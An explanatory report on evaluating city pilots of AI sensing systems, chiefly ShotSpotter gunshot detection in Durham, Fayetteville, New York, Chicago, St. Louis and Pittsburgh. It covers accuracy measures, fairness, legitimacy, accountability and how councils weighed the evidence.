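# Evaluating city pilots of AI sensing systems for fairness, legitimacy and accountability as well as accuracy

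## What a city sensor pilot is, and what an evaluation of it has to show

A sensing-based decision system is software that turns sound, video, satellite images or inspection records into an alert, a score or a ranking that people act on. Police departments use microphones that pick up gunfire and cameras that compare faces with a watchlist. In Flint, Michigan, a model predicted which homes had lead pipes, and charities have used satellite images to help decide who gets aid. Before committing to such a system, a city often runs a pilot, which is a time-limited live deployment meant to help it decide whether to adopt, change or stop the system.

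A pilot takes place on real streets and its errors affect residents, so it can answer questions that a laboratory test cannot. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) distinguishes testing software against technical benchmarks from impact evaluation, which establishes whether, how and why an intervention had its intended results. City pilots need both, and they also raise questions of fairness and authority that accuracy figures cannot settle.

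### From the sensor to the resident

In a pilot of street microphones that detect gunfire, for example, somebody first decides which districts get them. When the microphones pick up a bang, a model classifies it, and the system issues an alert if the score is high enough. A person reviews the alert and police drive to the spot. An ambulance may then arrive sooner, or an officer may stop a passer-by who had nothing to do with the noise. The downstream effect is this change in what happens to people, and a mistake at any earlier step can make it worse.

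A city decides where to put sensors before any software runs. In New York, the police department's first gunshot-detection contract covered about 15 square miles in precincts with the most confirmed shootings and many emergency calls about gunfire, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*. That rule is defensible, but it means every false alert falls on those precincts.

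Other placement patterns are harder to defend. Sheng, Yao and Goel (2021), in *Surveilling Surveillance*, searched 1.6 million street images from 16 cities for surveillance cameras. In the ten US cities, cameras were denser where more non-white residents lived, even after the researchers adjusted for land use. They also counted private cameras, so city governments are not solely responsible. Sensors that benefit residents may show the opposite pattern. *Estimating Black Carbon Concentration from Urban Traffic Using Vision-Based Machine Learning* (2025) cites research that found low-cost air-quality sensors in the US were more available in higher-income, predominantly white areas. Some researchers call an area without nearby sensors a "sensor desert", and *Cellular LTE and Solar Energy Harvesting for Long-Term, Reliable Urban Sensor Networks* (2023) cites their point that placement also affects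 how residents see the distribution of resources and harms in their city.

Cities often cannot measure what they care about, so they train a model to predict a proxy. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) describes a tool for forecasting child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its builders used repeat reports about a child and placement in foster care as proxies for abuse. Community members disproportionately reported Black and biracial families, so the tool partly predicted who would be suspected of abuse. A sensor model trained on labels from police reports could have the same problem. It may also do worse in a new city, or in the same city some years later, because conditions differ from those in its training data.

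Someone must then set the threshold at which a score becomes an alert. A lower threshold catches more real events but also sends people out to more false alarms. How the score is displayed matters too. Levy and colleagues cite a court tool that scored defendants from 1 to 6 for the risk that they would not return for trial. About 90% of those with the lowest score returned, compared with about 70% of those with the highest. A judge who sees only a 1 or a 6 would probably imagine a wider gap. Uncertainty disclosure, telling users or the public how likely an output is to be wrong, would help here.

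A human reviewer can discard false alerts but cannot recover an event that never triggered one. Reviewers also tend to defer to software even when they are free to overrule it, which is known as automation bias. But Levy and colleagues report that some police officers disregarded the locations that predictive software recommended. An evaluation has to test the software with its users to detect either response.

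Finally, actions taken on a system's output affect the data collected later. More patrols in a district lead to more arrests there, so if police retrain a model on their own arrest records, its output will direct patrols to the same district again.

### What a pilot can count

Suppose that the microphones in a pilot district pick up 10,000 bangs in a year, of which 200 are gunfire. These invented figures show how the system might sort them:

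| | Gunfire | Something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| No alert | 40 | 9,560 | 9,600 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of bangs that are gunfire, here 2%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 160 of 400, or 40%. Recall is the share of gunfire events that the system detects, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Operational yield is the share of alerts that lead to a useful action. If officers find a victim, a witness or a bullet casing after 60 of the 400 alerts, the operational yield is 15%.

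Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If the same system operates in a quieter district, where 50 of 10,000 bangs are gunshots, it still detects 80% of the gunshots (40) and wrongly flags about 2.4% of the other bangs (roughly 244). Its precision drops to 14%. A city that pilots in its most violent district and assumes the same precision everywhere else will overestimate the share of alerts in other districts that are real gunshots.

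A pilot normally fills in only the top row of the table, because each alert leaves a record with a time, a place and an officer's report, while a missed gunshot leaves no record unless somebody phones the police or gets hurt. To find the misses, an evaluator needs ground truth, which is an independent record of what happened. Official records of gunfire are a poor source because, as Carr and Doleac (2016) point out, the police never learn of some gun violence. In Fayetteville, North Carolina, the Wilson Center for Science and Justice (2025) had a police workbook of what officers found after alerts from ShotSpotter, a widely used gunshot detector. The workbook had no outcomes for incidents that only residents had reported, so the Center could not compare the alerts with ordinary 911 calls.

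The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Analyzing Acoustic Gunshot Detection System Data*, part of a guide that Dennis Mares wrote for police departments, treats misses as easier to identify than false alerts. To find misses, an analyst lists the outdoor assaults and homicides with gunshot victims and looks for an alert that matches each one. The guide puts the usual miss rate at around 20%. False alerts are harder to confirm because an officer who finds nothing may have come to a firework or to a real shot that left no trace.

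Both views are valid within limits. Recall calculated from victims covers only shootings that hit someone, which may not be typical of gunfire in general. If a pilot counts only confirmed alerts as correct, its "precision" is a confirmation rate, and true precision is probably somewhat higher.

Evaluators can measure recall if they deliberately build a ground-truth dataset. Sheng and colleagues took a list of 2,660 known cameras in San Francisco, labelled 13,240 nearby street images by hand, and tested their model on images held back from training. Precision was 0.58 and recall 0.63. In the main study, they had people check every detection, then scaled up the verified count to allow for cameras the model had missed. The weakness of this method is that it applied the recall measured in San Francisco to Seoul and Paris too. A city could similarly estimate how much its own system misses by sending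 inspectors to a random sample of places the system did not flag.

Accurate detection may not make anyone safer. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that arrests and seized guns are easy to count but rise with police effort. Cities also tend to install sensors when shootings are unusually high, and shootings might have fallen afterward anyway. The Center's guide therefore recommends, at a minimum, a comparison with a similar area that has no sensors. In its example from East Palo Alto, California, police directed patrols and community outreach at hot spots the sensors had identified. Shootings fell by 52% in the targeted areas, but they also fell by 41% across the whole city, so much of the drop may have had other causes. Uneven implementation made the remaining difference hard to interpret.

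Some effects don't appear in crime figures. The City of Minneapolis' *Landscape of Municipal Analysis on Gunshot Detection Systems* lists, among the things to examine, whether the technology changes residents' willingness to call 911 and whether its benefits outweigh those of other safety services the city could have paid for.

### Three meanings of fairness

Software has equal error rates if it misses the same share of real events, and wrongly flags the same share of harmless ones, in every group. If a face-recognition camera meets this standard, a Black passer-by is no more likely than a white one to be mistaken for a suspect.

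Equal burden concerns the number of false alerts per resident. An equal error rate across the city does not reduce the burden on people who live with ten needless police visits a week.

Equal share of the benefit is about who gets the quicker ambulance, the mended road or the new pipe. An evaluator has to say how the shares are compared, such as per resident or per person in need, because the choice can change which districts should get more.

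Suppose the software wrongly flags 2% of harmless bangs as gunfire in two districts of equal population. One district is beside a rail yard and has 5,000 such bangs a year, while the other has 1,000. The error rates are equal, but the noisier district gets 100 false alerts a year and the other gets 20. Raising the noisier district's threshold until it also gets 20 would equalize the number of false alerts, but the error rates would then differ. The system would also probably miss more real shootings there, so residents would benefit less from it.

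Officials should decide which of these gives way, and it is better if they do so openly. Levy and colleagues observe that if nobody settles the policy behind a prediction target beforehand, the people who build the model settle it through their design. The same seems to be true of thresholds and sensor maps. The stakes are also already uneven, because people with the least money have the most contact with government agencies and so are the most exposed to the systems those agencies run.

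### Authority, answers and the chance to object

A system could do well on all of these measures even if the city has no right to operate it. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that the question of whether someone should have a power (legitimacy) comes before the question of how they use it (fairness). On this view, people who debate only a camera network's error rates have already accepted that the city should have the network.

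Normative legitimacy means that a system has lawful authority and a fair decision process behind it. A recorded council vote to approve the particular use, held after public notice, would be evidence of it. But the vote may not cover every policy choice. Stone and Mittelstadt note that automation often leaves real policy choices to outside experts whom nobody authorised to make them. A vendor that sets the alert threshold could be one of them.

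Perceived legitimacy is whether the people affected accept the system, and a survey is the natural way to measure it. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020), for example, compared how people rated decisions by politicians, by software, and by politicians choosing among the software's suggestions. This step is easy to skip. In London, Ontario, which built a model to predict chronic homelessness, staff believed their safeguards had raised public trust. But *Building AI Governance in Municipalities from the Ground Up* (Sieber, Brandusescu and van Geuns, 2026) reports that the city had collected no formal public feedback.

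The public can also be wrong to accept a system, because people stop questioning what they meet every day, software looks objective, and vendors often keep its workings secret. Stone and Mittelstadt therefore treat approval as a rough guide at best. They would still measure it, because an operator that depends on public support can come under pressure to change.

Accountability requires an identifiable body that must explain a decision, answer questions about it and face consequences. One example of evidence for it comes from Oakland, California, where the council approved a hub for analysing video and sensor feeds in 2010 and few residents noticed. When the police and fire departments sought money for a large expansion in 2013, residents protested, and the council passed a resolution that scaled the project back and set up a citizen task force. By contrast, when Stanford Medical Center's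 Covid-19 vaccine allocation put senior administrators ahead of frontline staff, personnel blamed a "very complex algorithm". According to Levy and colleagues, the algorithm had correctly applied the rules that people had given it.

Auditability means that outsiders can obtain records that let them reconstruct what the system and its users did. A log linking each alert to the sensor data, the reviewer's decision and the outcome on the street would count, provided an auditor has actually obtained it. Even basic information can be unavailable. New York's police told the City Comptroller that the vendor of their gunshot sensors does not disclose the sensors' exact locations even to them.

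Contestability means that affected people can dispute an output, or the system itself, and get a response that can change it. Evidence of this would be a complaints log that shows how many disputes led to a correction. Without a way to dispute the system, people may only be able to protest. Boston's school district ran a competition for an algorithm to reset bus routes and school start times, and the winning entry met the district's stated goals. But families could not adjust it, and the district partly abandoned the project after a fierce backlash.

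The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) reports that only 8 of 36 member countries have a way for citizens to give feedback or complain about government AI, and only 11 audit systems after deployment. These figures are for national governments, so city governments may do better or worse.

### Pilots and demonstrations

Many trials are called "pilots" but test nothing. In *Trying It Out*, a review for the UK Cabinet Office, Jowell (2003) wanted to reserve the word for rigorous early evaluations of policies that could still be changed. A demonstration is meant to show a system at work and win people over. Four features distinguish a pilot from a demonstration, and an outsider can check for each.

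The UK government's *Test and Learn* (2026) tells teams to agree their decision criteria before testing begins, since they may otherwise give early good news more weight than mixed or bad results. Before a pilot of gunshot sensors, a city might decide how much faster help must arrive and how many false alerts per thousand residents it will tolerate. These criteria can later become the claims in an assurance case, a documented argument that links each claim about a system to its evidence and known weaknesses.

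A pilot also has an independent evaluator and a comparison, such as a similar district without sensors, for estimating what would have happened anyway. Jowell recommends that the ministers and officials closest to a policy keep their distance from decisions about the pilot's methods and the release of its findings. In a city, the same reasoning applies to the vendor and the department that wants the equipment.

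The last feature is a decision that the result can change, and even careful trials can lack one. *The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences* (Ettelt, Mays and Allen, 2015) examines three English health and social care programmes that had independent academic evaluators. One randomly assigned people to receive either their own social care budget or the usual services. Less than a year in, a new minister announced that individual budgets would become national policy. The pilot sites then had to prepare for the roll-out while explaining to the control group why they were still withholding the budgets. Another programme tested remote health monitoring in a randomised trial with over 6,000 participants. Some local managers had joined expecting to show other areas how to use the technology, and were surprised to learn that the trial was testing whether it worked.

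The researchers had picked these programmes as examples of robust evaluation, so ordinary pilots are unlikely to do better. A demonstration can still be worth running, because it teaches staff to operate the equipment and exposes practical faults. Jowell accepts trials of delivery as pilots, provided their purpose is clear from the start. A demonstration does harm when a city presents it as proof that a system works. Only 10 of the 36 countries in the OECD survey reported measuring any impact of their government AI, and the OECD links weak measurement to the spread of pilots with little potential to scale.

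Jowell counts a pilot that exposes a flawed policy as a success, because it may have averted a larger failure. You can often tell whether a city was ever prepared for that outcome by comparing when it wrote down its criteria, when the evaluator reported, and when it signed the long-term contract.

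## Durham: a year of gunshot sensors, judged by data and by residents

Durham, North Carolina, piloted ShotSpotter, SoundThinking's gunshot detection system, from 15 December 2022 to 14 December 2023. Its sensors covered three square miles in the east and southeast of the city. Earlier councils had blocked the system for years because they feared over-policing of Black neighbourhoods, according to Axios' *How ShotSpotter did in Durham during its one-year pilot* (2024). Researchers for Duke University's Wilson Center for Science and Justice studied the pilot by comparing the alerts with police records and asking residents what they thought of the system.

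### From a bang to a patrol car

Locating a gunshot takes several microphones, which the sound reaches at slightly different times. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so if one microphone picks up the bang a second before another, the source is about 343 metres closer to it. The points on the map that fit that description form a curve. A third microphone adds another curve, and the gun is where the curves cross. Extra microphones help to rule out false crossings. Echoes can still cause mistakes, because when a building blocks the direct path, the sound takes a longer route and the calculated position shifts.

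Software discards sounds that are unlikely to be gunshots and sends the rest to SoundThinking's review centre, where trained staff decide whether each one was gunfire. The staff published 93% of Durham's alerts within 60 seconds of the first shot, according to Cook and Soliman's *Evaluation of Durham’s ShotSpotter Installation* (2024). An alert gives the time, coordinates and number of shots, and goes straight to the computers in patrol cars. The system is not designed to pick up gunfire indoors or inside vehicles, guns with silencers, or the smallest calibres.

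Durham's police normally sent two cars to each alert, without lights or sirens. Their orders barred officers from detaining or arresting anyone solely because of an alert.

### Matching alerts with calls and evidence

The city chose the pilot area because it had a lot of gun violence. It covers 2.7% of Durham's land but had 29% of the shootings that wounded or killed someone between 2019 and 2022. Cook and Soliman sorted every report of gunfire there by whether it came from the sensors, a resident's 911 call, or both. They counted a shooting as confirmed if officers found evidence of it and filed a crime report.

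| Source of the report | Confirmed, someone hit | Confirmed, nobody hit | Unconfirmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors only | 2 | 71 | 752 | 825 |
| 911 call only | 26 | 87 | 295 | 408 |
| Both | 24 | 72 | 118 | 214 |
| Total | 52 | 230 | 1,165 | 1,447 |

The sensors more than doubled the number of notifications. Of the 1,447 notifications, 57% came from the sensors alone, 28% from calls alone and 15% from both. Of the 282 confirmed shootings, 26% were reported by the sensors alone, 40% by calls alone and 34% by both.

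Officers confirmed 9% of sensor-only alerts, compared with 28% of call-only reports and 45% of those that came from both a sensor and a call. Some of the other 91% of sensor-only alerts may have been real shots that left no trace, and Cook and Soliman had no way to estimate how many were false. The comparison may also be slightly biased against the sensors, because a caller can tell officers what happened and where to look, which probably makes a real shooting easier to confirm.

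The sensors produced alerts for 60% of all confirmed shootings. This somewhat overstates recall, because the total includes 73 shootings that police knew about only from the sensors. The 209 confirmed shootings that residents reported are a more independent test, and the sensors picked up 96 of them, or 46%. Residents reported 57% of the 169 confirmed shootings that the sensors picked up. These figures leave out any shots that both residents and the sensors missed.

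Gunfire wounded or killed someone in 52 incidents. Residents called 911 about 50 of them, while the sensors produced alerts for 26. Tom Chittum of SoundThinking objected that the figure includes indoor shootings, which the system isn't meant to detect (The Duke Chronicle, *Duke study presented before ShotSpotter shutdown vote shows mixed results*, 2024).

Cook and Soliman attribute eight of the 26 missed shootings, in which 14 people were victims, to failures of the system. In three cases a reviewer wrongly decided that the sound was not a gunshot, in four the sensors sent no signal, and in one the alert gave the wrong location. If the other 18 shootings were all outside what the system is designed to detect, it caught 26 of 34, or 76%. But a city deciding how far to rely on the sensors also needs to know that they caught only 26 of all 52 shootings, or 50%, because people shot indoors also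 need an ambulance.

### Faster arrivals and extra patrols

On the day the sensors went live, Durham's police also raised the priority of gunshot reports across the city. A before-and-after comparison could not have separated the sensors' effect from that of the new rule, so Cook and Soliman compared the change in the pilot area with the change in the rest of Durham. They left out sensor-only alerts, which had no counterpart in 2022.

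In the pilot area, the median time from notification to an officer's arrival fell by 130 seconds, from 462 to 332. In the rest of the city it fell by 56 seconds, from 604 to 548. The difference is 74 seconds, or 1.2 minutes, and this is their estimate of what the sensors contributed. The slowest responses improved more: at the 90th percentile the extra gain was 218 seconds. (The report's conclusions say 114 seconds, but this doesn't match its own data.)

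The gain was probably larger for shootings that the sensors detected, because only about a third of the 911 reports in this comparison also had an alert. The estimate assumes that response times in both areas would otherwise have fallen by the same amount. Nobody can properly check this with only one pilot area and one comparison area. Cook and Soliman call the design "far from definitive" as a test of cause and effect.

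The data show no sign that faster arrival helped officers solve more shootings. For incidents that residents reported, the rates of arrests, evidence collection and witness interviews changed about as much in the pilot area as elsewhere. When someone was shot, the share of cases with an arrest fell from 26.8% to 18.9% in the pilot area and from 29.9% to 28% in the rest of the city, but the number of cases is small enough that the difference may be due to chance.

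The clearer benefit came from shootings that nobody phoned in. Officers collected evidence at 71 of the 73 confirmed shootings that only the sensors reported. Of the 29 incidents in the pilot area that led to an arrest, seven were among these 73, although one of those seven arrests was a traffic citation unrelated to the gunfire.

The sensors may also have saved a life, though nobody can confirm it. In July 2023, officers reached a badly wounded victim less than four minutes after a shooting and stopped the bleeding. The first alert had come 47 seconds before the first 911 call. The pilot cost Durham about $225,000, including the link to the dispatch system, and the US Environmental Protection Agency values a life at $11.4 million in its cost-benefit analyses. By that standard, one life saved every year or two would justify the expense. Cook and Soliman add that a city with a limited budget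 should also ask whether the same money would do more good elsewhere.

They could not tell whether the sensors reduced gun violence, because even a 10% reduction would have been indistinguishable from normal variation between quarters. Shootings rose by 11% from 2022 to 2023, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Durham City Council votes to end controversial ShotSpotter program* (2024). For the same reason, this increase does not show that the system failed.

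The 825 sensor-only alerts added 2.3 police deployments a day. This increased calls of the same priority by only about 2% citywide, but all of the extra deployments were within three square miles. About twice a day, police went to a spot there that nobody had called about and found no evidence of a shooting.

The police received no complaints about these visits. That is reassuring but fairly weak evidence, because people who distrust the police may not complain to them. A count of the bystanders whom officers stopped or searched after an alert would have been more informative, but the evaluation does not include one. Cook and Soliman suggest reducing the burden by giving lower priority to alerts for only one or two shots. They estimate that this would have affected 60% of alerts but only 30% of the confirmed shootings that the sensors picked up.

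### What 30 residents said

The Wilson Center held nine focus groups and two individual interviews with 30 residents in July 2023, seven months into the pilot, to learn how people in the pilot area felt about the system, which police records could not show. Kelly, Weis Gammell and Bass-Patel (2024), in *ShotSpotter in Durham, NC*, report recruiting participants through neighbourhood email lists, community organisations, local meetings, social media, a television interview, flyers and door-to-door visits, and paying each $20. The groups had two to five members and talked for about 45 minutes. The researchers then sorted the comments by theme.

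Most participants had noticed no change in policing, and the four who had noticed one described it favourably. Two of them lived in McDougald Terrace, a public housing community, and said officers used to take 30 or 40 minutes to respond to calls but now came almost at once. No participant credited the sensors with reducing gun violence.

Two residents of the Southside neighbourhood noticed that neighbours messaged one another less to work out where shots had come from once the sensors were running, a change that police records would miss. Most participants said the sensors did not affect whether they would call 911. Calls about gunfire did fall by 11.8% in the pilot area, compared with 2.1% elsewhere, but Cook and Soliman could not tell whether residents were calling less or hearing fewer shots.

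People objected mainly out of mistrust rather than because of anything they had experienced. In five groups, participants suspected that the company cared more about money than about helping the community. In six, they thought council members had a political stake in the system's success. Some wondered whether the microphones recorded conversations. Many wanted the city to spend the money instead on housing, jobs or HEART, a city programme that sends unarmed teams to people in a mental health crisis. Six participants feared that officers would arrive without knowing the context and respond too aggressively. One said that when police respond to shots fired, "everybody I see is a suspect".

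The way the city introduced the system also caused resentment. Only three participants had heard of community meetings with a ShotSpotter representative, and one who had attended a meeting said the company was selling the technology rather than asking for opinions. Many had learned of the sensors only after they were in place. Most of those who discussed the evaluation did not know which measures the council would use, and only one participant mentioned that a person reviews the sounds before an alert goes out. The council's 4–3 vote gave the pilot formal authority, but these residents did not feel they had been part of the decision.

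At the end of each session, the moderator asked whether Durham should keep the system. Twenty of the 30 participants gave an answer the researchers could classify. Two supported keeping it, eight opposed it, and ten were unsure or said it depended, often on better data.

Eight participants opposed the sensors and two supported them, but a sample of 20 is too small to show what share of the district held either view. Even if the sample had been random, the true share of firm opponents could have been anywhere from about 19% to 64%. But Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that people with free time, transport and an interest in local politics were more likely to take part, and five of the nine pilot neighbourhoods they list had no participants. The researchers also did not record anyone's race, income or education, so they could not say whether views differed between groups. That is a serious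 gap, because several participants said that police treated their Black neighbours worse.

The lack of reported bad experiences calls for similar caution. If none of 30 randomly chosen people reports a harm, up to about 10% of the population could still have suffered it. Harm from policing may well fall on a small number of people, such as young men who are often out on the street, and a study like this could easily miss them.

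Focus groups are better at finding out why people hold their views than how many people hold them. A few conversations are enough to establish that some residents objected because nobody had consulted them, and a city can act on that without knowing how many did. A city needs a survey of a representative sample to find out what share of residents accept a system. ShotSpotter commissioned a citywide survey about gunshot detection in Chicago, with advice from the National Policing Institute, but the company had an interest in the result.

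### The council's two votes

Durham's council had committed to deciding based on the pilot's data, and the police posted figures on a public dashboard. The evaluation was reasonably independent. The police requested it and supplied the records, but the Wilson Center did the work for free and made no recommendation. Philip Cook disclosed that he had spoken at a SoundThinking staff meeting in January 2024, shortly before the report came out. The company paid his travel expenses but no fee.

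The council had no agreed definition of success. Before the pilot, council member Jillian Johnson had called for "reality-based metrics", as Axios' *Durham to test whether ShotSpotter can reduce shootings* (2022) reported, but members were still arguing about the system's purpose after the pilot ended. In an exchange described in INDY Week's *Durham council votes no on ShotSpotter contract extension*, Mark-Anthony Middleton, who supported the system, said that nobody had ever promised less gun violence, only faster responses. Javiera Caballero replied by reading out a 2019 statement in which the company called ShotSpotter a critical part of a "gun violence reduction strategy". The evaluation had found faster responses but was inconclusive about whether violence had fallen, so both could claim it supported their side.

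On 18 December 2023, four days after the pilot ended, the council voted 4–2 against extending the service for three months. Neither study was available yet, and Middleton argued that members should see the data first, according to INDY Week's *Durham council opts out of ShotSpotter for now*. On 4 March 2024, after the Duke researchers had presented their results, the council rejected a three-year contract worth about $650,000, again by 4–2.

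Council members did cite the performance study. The 9th Street Journal's *Council shoots down ShotSpotter — again* reports that Chelsea Cook, who voted no, pointed out that the sensors alone had reported only two of the shootings with a wounded victim. She described the remaining incidents, more than 90, as duplicates of 911 calls. Her description left out the 71 confirmed shootings in which nobody was hurt and nobody called. Nate Baker also cited the Duke data. Carl Rist called the results inconclusive and mentioned residents' scepticism, by which he may have meant the focus groups or the speakers at that night's hearing.

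About 20 people spoke at the hearing. Three said they lived in the pilot area, and one of those three was the only speaker who supported the system. Mayor Leonardo Williams voted to keep it and said the people he had talked to were in favour, according to ABC11's *Durham City Council rejects ShotSpotter by 4-2 vote* (2024). Neither the speakers nor the mayor's contacts were a representative sample.

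The evaluation's influence on the outcome is unclear. The margin was the same as in December, and Caballero said she had also opposed the system in 2019 and 2022. The study may have given members better arguments without changing many votes.

### Fayetteville's missing records

Fayetteville, about 90 minutes' drive to the south, installed the same system in September 2023 and later asked the Wilson Center to evaluate it. Because the police could not supply outcomes for 911 calls, Gettleman and Kendall (2025), in *Evaluation of Fayetteville’s ShotSpotter Installation*, could not produce a table like Durham's. They tried three substitutes for a confirmed shooting instead:

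| What counted as confirmation | Sensors only | 911 call only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report had a police incident number | 17.8% | 18.0% | 49.1% |
| That number matched a published crime against a person | 1.5% | 5.8% | 13.2% |
| Police records of the alert showed evidence, a victim, a witness, an arrest or a case report | 23.7% | No data | 67.2% |

Sensor alerts were as reliable as residents' calls by the incident-number measure, but calls were almost four times as likely as alerts to lead to a confirmed crime by the published-crime measure. The sensors did best on the broadest measure, which doesn't cover calls. The comparisons in the table are rough because the figures for calls cover the whole city and begin before the sensors arrived. Fayetteville could safely conclude only that an alert with a matching call was much more likely to be confirmed than an alert alone.

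The same gap weakens the evidence on speed. Police dispatched officers in about 69 seconds after a sensor-only alert, compared with 204 seconds after a call alone. But Fayetteville's officers had orders to watch for sensor alerts and respond without waiting to be dispatched, so some of the gain may have come from that rule rather than from the microphones. Gettleman and Kendall also had no outcomes for the calls, so they could not tell whether arriving sooner had helped investigations or victims.

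The council requested the evaluation in September 2024, after the sensors had been running for a year. If it had planned the study before installation, it could have told officers to record the result of every gunshot report in the same way, whatever its source. The police department's own figures did not make up for this. CityView's *Duke study casts doubt on effectiveness of ShotSpotter in Fayetteville* reports that the police chief told the council officers had linked 250 alerts to 239 bullet casings. When a member asked what percentage of those alerts had supporting evidence, the chief could not say.

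Fayetteville's council voted 8–2 to renew its contract for a year anyway. Phoenix also renewed its contract in late 2026, for $6 million, as Buchanan (2026) reports in *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*. But Fayetteville's council also voted 9–1 to improve its data on the alerts. Mario Benavente, who proposed the change, told CityView that the city had been coding only the incidents where officers found evidence of gunfire, and not those where they found nothing or could not be sure.

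## New York and Chicago: auditing gunshot alerts and measuring their side effects

New York and Chicago had both used ShotSpotter for years, over far larger areas than Durham's pilot covered, before public auditors checked what its alerts led to. By mid-2023, New York's police had paid $45.4 million for a system that covered 90 square miles. Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract in 2018 for 12 of its 22 police districts. As in Durham, officers in both cities usually found nothing at the scene of an alert. Two economists later used Chicago's records to study how the time officers spend checking alerts affects people who call 911 about other emergencies.

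### New York's 90% standard

New York's contract required the company to detect at least 90% of ordinary outdoor gunfire and locate it to within 25 metres. The city calculated a monthly score for each borough:

Score = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed as other sounds)

This measure resembles recall, but it counts every alert as a success, whether or not anyone fired a gun. In January 2022, the company sent 102 alerts in Manhattan, missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed two. It scored 102 out of 122, or 84%, so it failed. If it had also sent 100 false alerts for fireworks that month, its score would have risen to 202 out of 222, or 91%, and it would have passed.

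Recall is very different when only confirmed shootings are counted. In July 2022, police confirmed 20% of alerts across the city. If they had confirmed the same share of Manhattan's 102 alerts that January, the system would have detected about 20 confirmed shootings and missed another 20, for a recall of 50%.

Manhattan's score fell short of the contract's standard in eight months of 2022, and the New York City Comptroller verified that the police had deducted the penalties from their payments to the company. But the penalties applied only to missed shootings, so the company was charged nothing for sending officers to false alarms.

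The Comptroller's auditors first examined July 2022, which had the lowest contract score, and September 2022, then the most recent month available. Police had confirmed 20% of alerts in July and 17% in September. Because these rates were so low, the auditors added January to June 2023, when the monthly rate was between 8% and 13%. They did not choose the months at random, so the results do not estimate the rate for the whole contract, but chance is unlikely to explain six consecutive months of low rates.

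They looked most closely at June 2023:

| What officers concluded | Alerts | Share | Average time spent | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% | Not included | Not included |
| Unconfirmed | 771 | 82% | 32 minutes | 411.2 |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% | 20 minutes | 15.7 |
| Total | 940 | 100% | | 426.9 |

The total assumes that one officer went to each alert, so it would double if two went. It is also approximate, because officers sometimes report the outcome before or after they leave the scene. The police replied that officers already on patrol handle the alerts without overtime. That addresses the effect on the budget, but those officers could have spent the time on other work.

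The police also rejected confirmed shootings as a measure of performance, arguing that the count covers only what officers find on their first visit and that later evidence may confirm more. The objection is reasonable, but the department did not record later confirmations, so nobody could tell how much difference they would make.

The department saw speed as the main benefit. The auditors found that officers reached alerts 98 seconds sooner on average than 911 calls about outdoor gunfire (3 minutes 50 seconds compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds). Published figures had suggested a gain of about five minutes, but they compared alerts with critical calls of all kinds, including robberies and burglaries. The police said the true gain was larger than 98 seconds because people hesitate before calling. They are probably right, though neither side could measure the delay. The sensors also detected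 some shootings that nobody reported. Of the 122 confirmed shootings in June, 33 had no 911 call.

The contract ran until December 2024, and the Comptroller advised the city not to renew it without a fuller evaluation. In June 2024, the police replied that there was no time for one and that losing the system might endanger the public. The auditors pointed out that almost six months remained. The police neither accepted nor rejected a recommendation to publish confirmation rates and officer hours, but warned that people unfamiliar with the data could misread it.

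### Why an unconfirmed alert may still be a gunshot

Officers call an alert unfounded when they conclude that something other than gunfire caused it, and unconfirmed when they find no evidence either way. Real gunfire can go unconfirmed because revolvers leave no casings, some shooters pick theirs up, and a single casing is easy to miss in the dark. Precision in New York's June figures was therefore between 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was false, and 95%, if every one was real.

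Chicago's figures have the same ambiguity. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), police responded to 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021 and recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them. That is 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome.

In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, SoundThinking objects that critics treat the other alerts as false. The company regards an alert as digital evidence of gunfire in itself, and cites an analysis by Edgeworth Analytics that put false alerts at 0.5% across all SoundThinking customers. It does not explain how Edgeworth identified the false alerts. If Edgeworth counted only alerts that somebody had shown to be false, it would have missed many others. New York's officers judged 5% of alerts unfounded in June 2023, ten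 times Edgeworth's figure.

Evidence from St. Louis shows that some unconfirmed alerts are real. Police there often return to search again after a first visit turns up nothing. Mares, Murphy and Maier, in *FY21 - SPI ShotSpotter Expansion Evaluation*, report that 3,713 of 16,729 follow-up investigations between January 2021 and September 2025, or 22%, found evidence of gunfire. (Murphy and Maier work for the St. Louis police.)

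They conclude that police eventually confirm about 28% of incidents citywide, but they get this figure by adding the 6% of incidents confirmed on the first visit to the 22% of follow-ups that led to confirmation. Police followed up only some incidents, so the two percentages have different totals and can't be added. Their counts imply about 13% citywide. In the newest sensor zone, which had about as many follow-ups as incidents, the counts imply about 28%.

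The confirmation rate therefore depends partly on how hard officers look. A fairer test compares alerts with 911 calls, since officers have to search for evidence after both. In St. Louis, the first response led to a crime report number for 4.2% of incidents reported only by sensors and 6.3% of those reported only by calls about shots fired, a much smaller gap than in Durham. A city could estimate precision better by thoroughly searching the locations of a random sample of unconfirmed alerts in daylight.

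### Quicker dispatch in Pittsburgh, but few arrests

Pittsburgh installed its first sensors in December 2014, and the system now covers about 19 of the city's 58 square miles. The City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) reports that, between 2018 and 2023, the average time from a report of gunfire to officers setting off was about 63% shorter for alerts than for 911 calls. The auditors did not measure when officers arrived, so the benefit to wounded people is unclear.

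Fewer than 1% of alerts led to an arrest, and the same was true of 911 calls. The auditors also found that, among gunfire reports that matched a record of a serious crime, alerts made up nearly 60% of the reports but only about 40% of the adult arrests. Confirmed gunshot injuries averaged just over 200 a year before the 2018 expansion and 200 a year afterwards. Without a comparison area, these figures cannot rule out an effect in either direction, but they give no sign of a large one.

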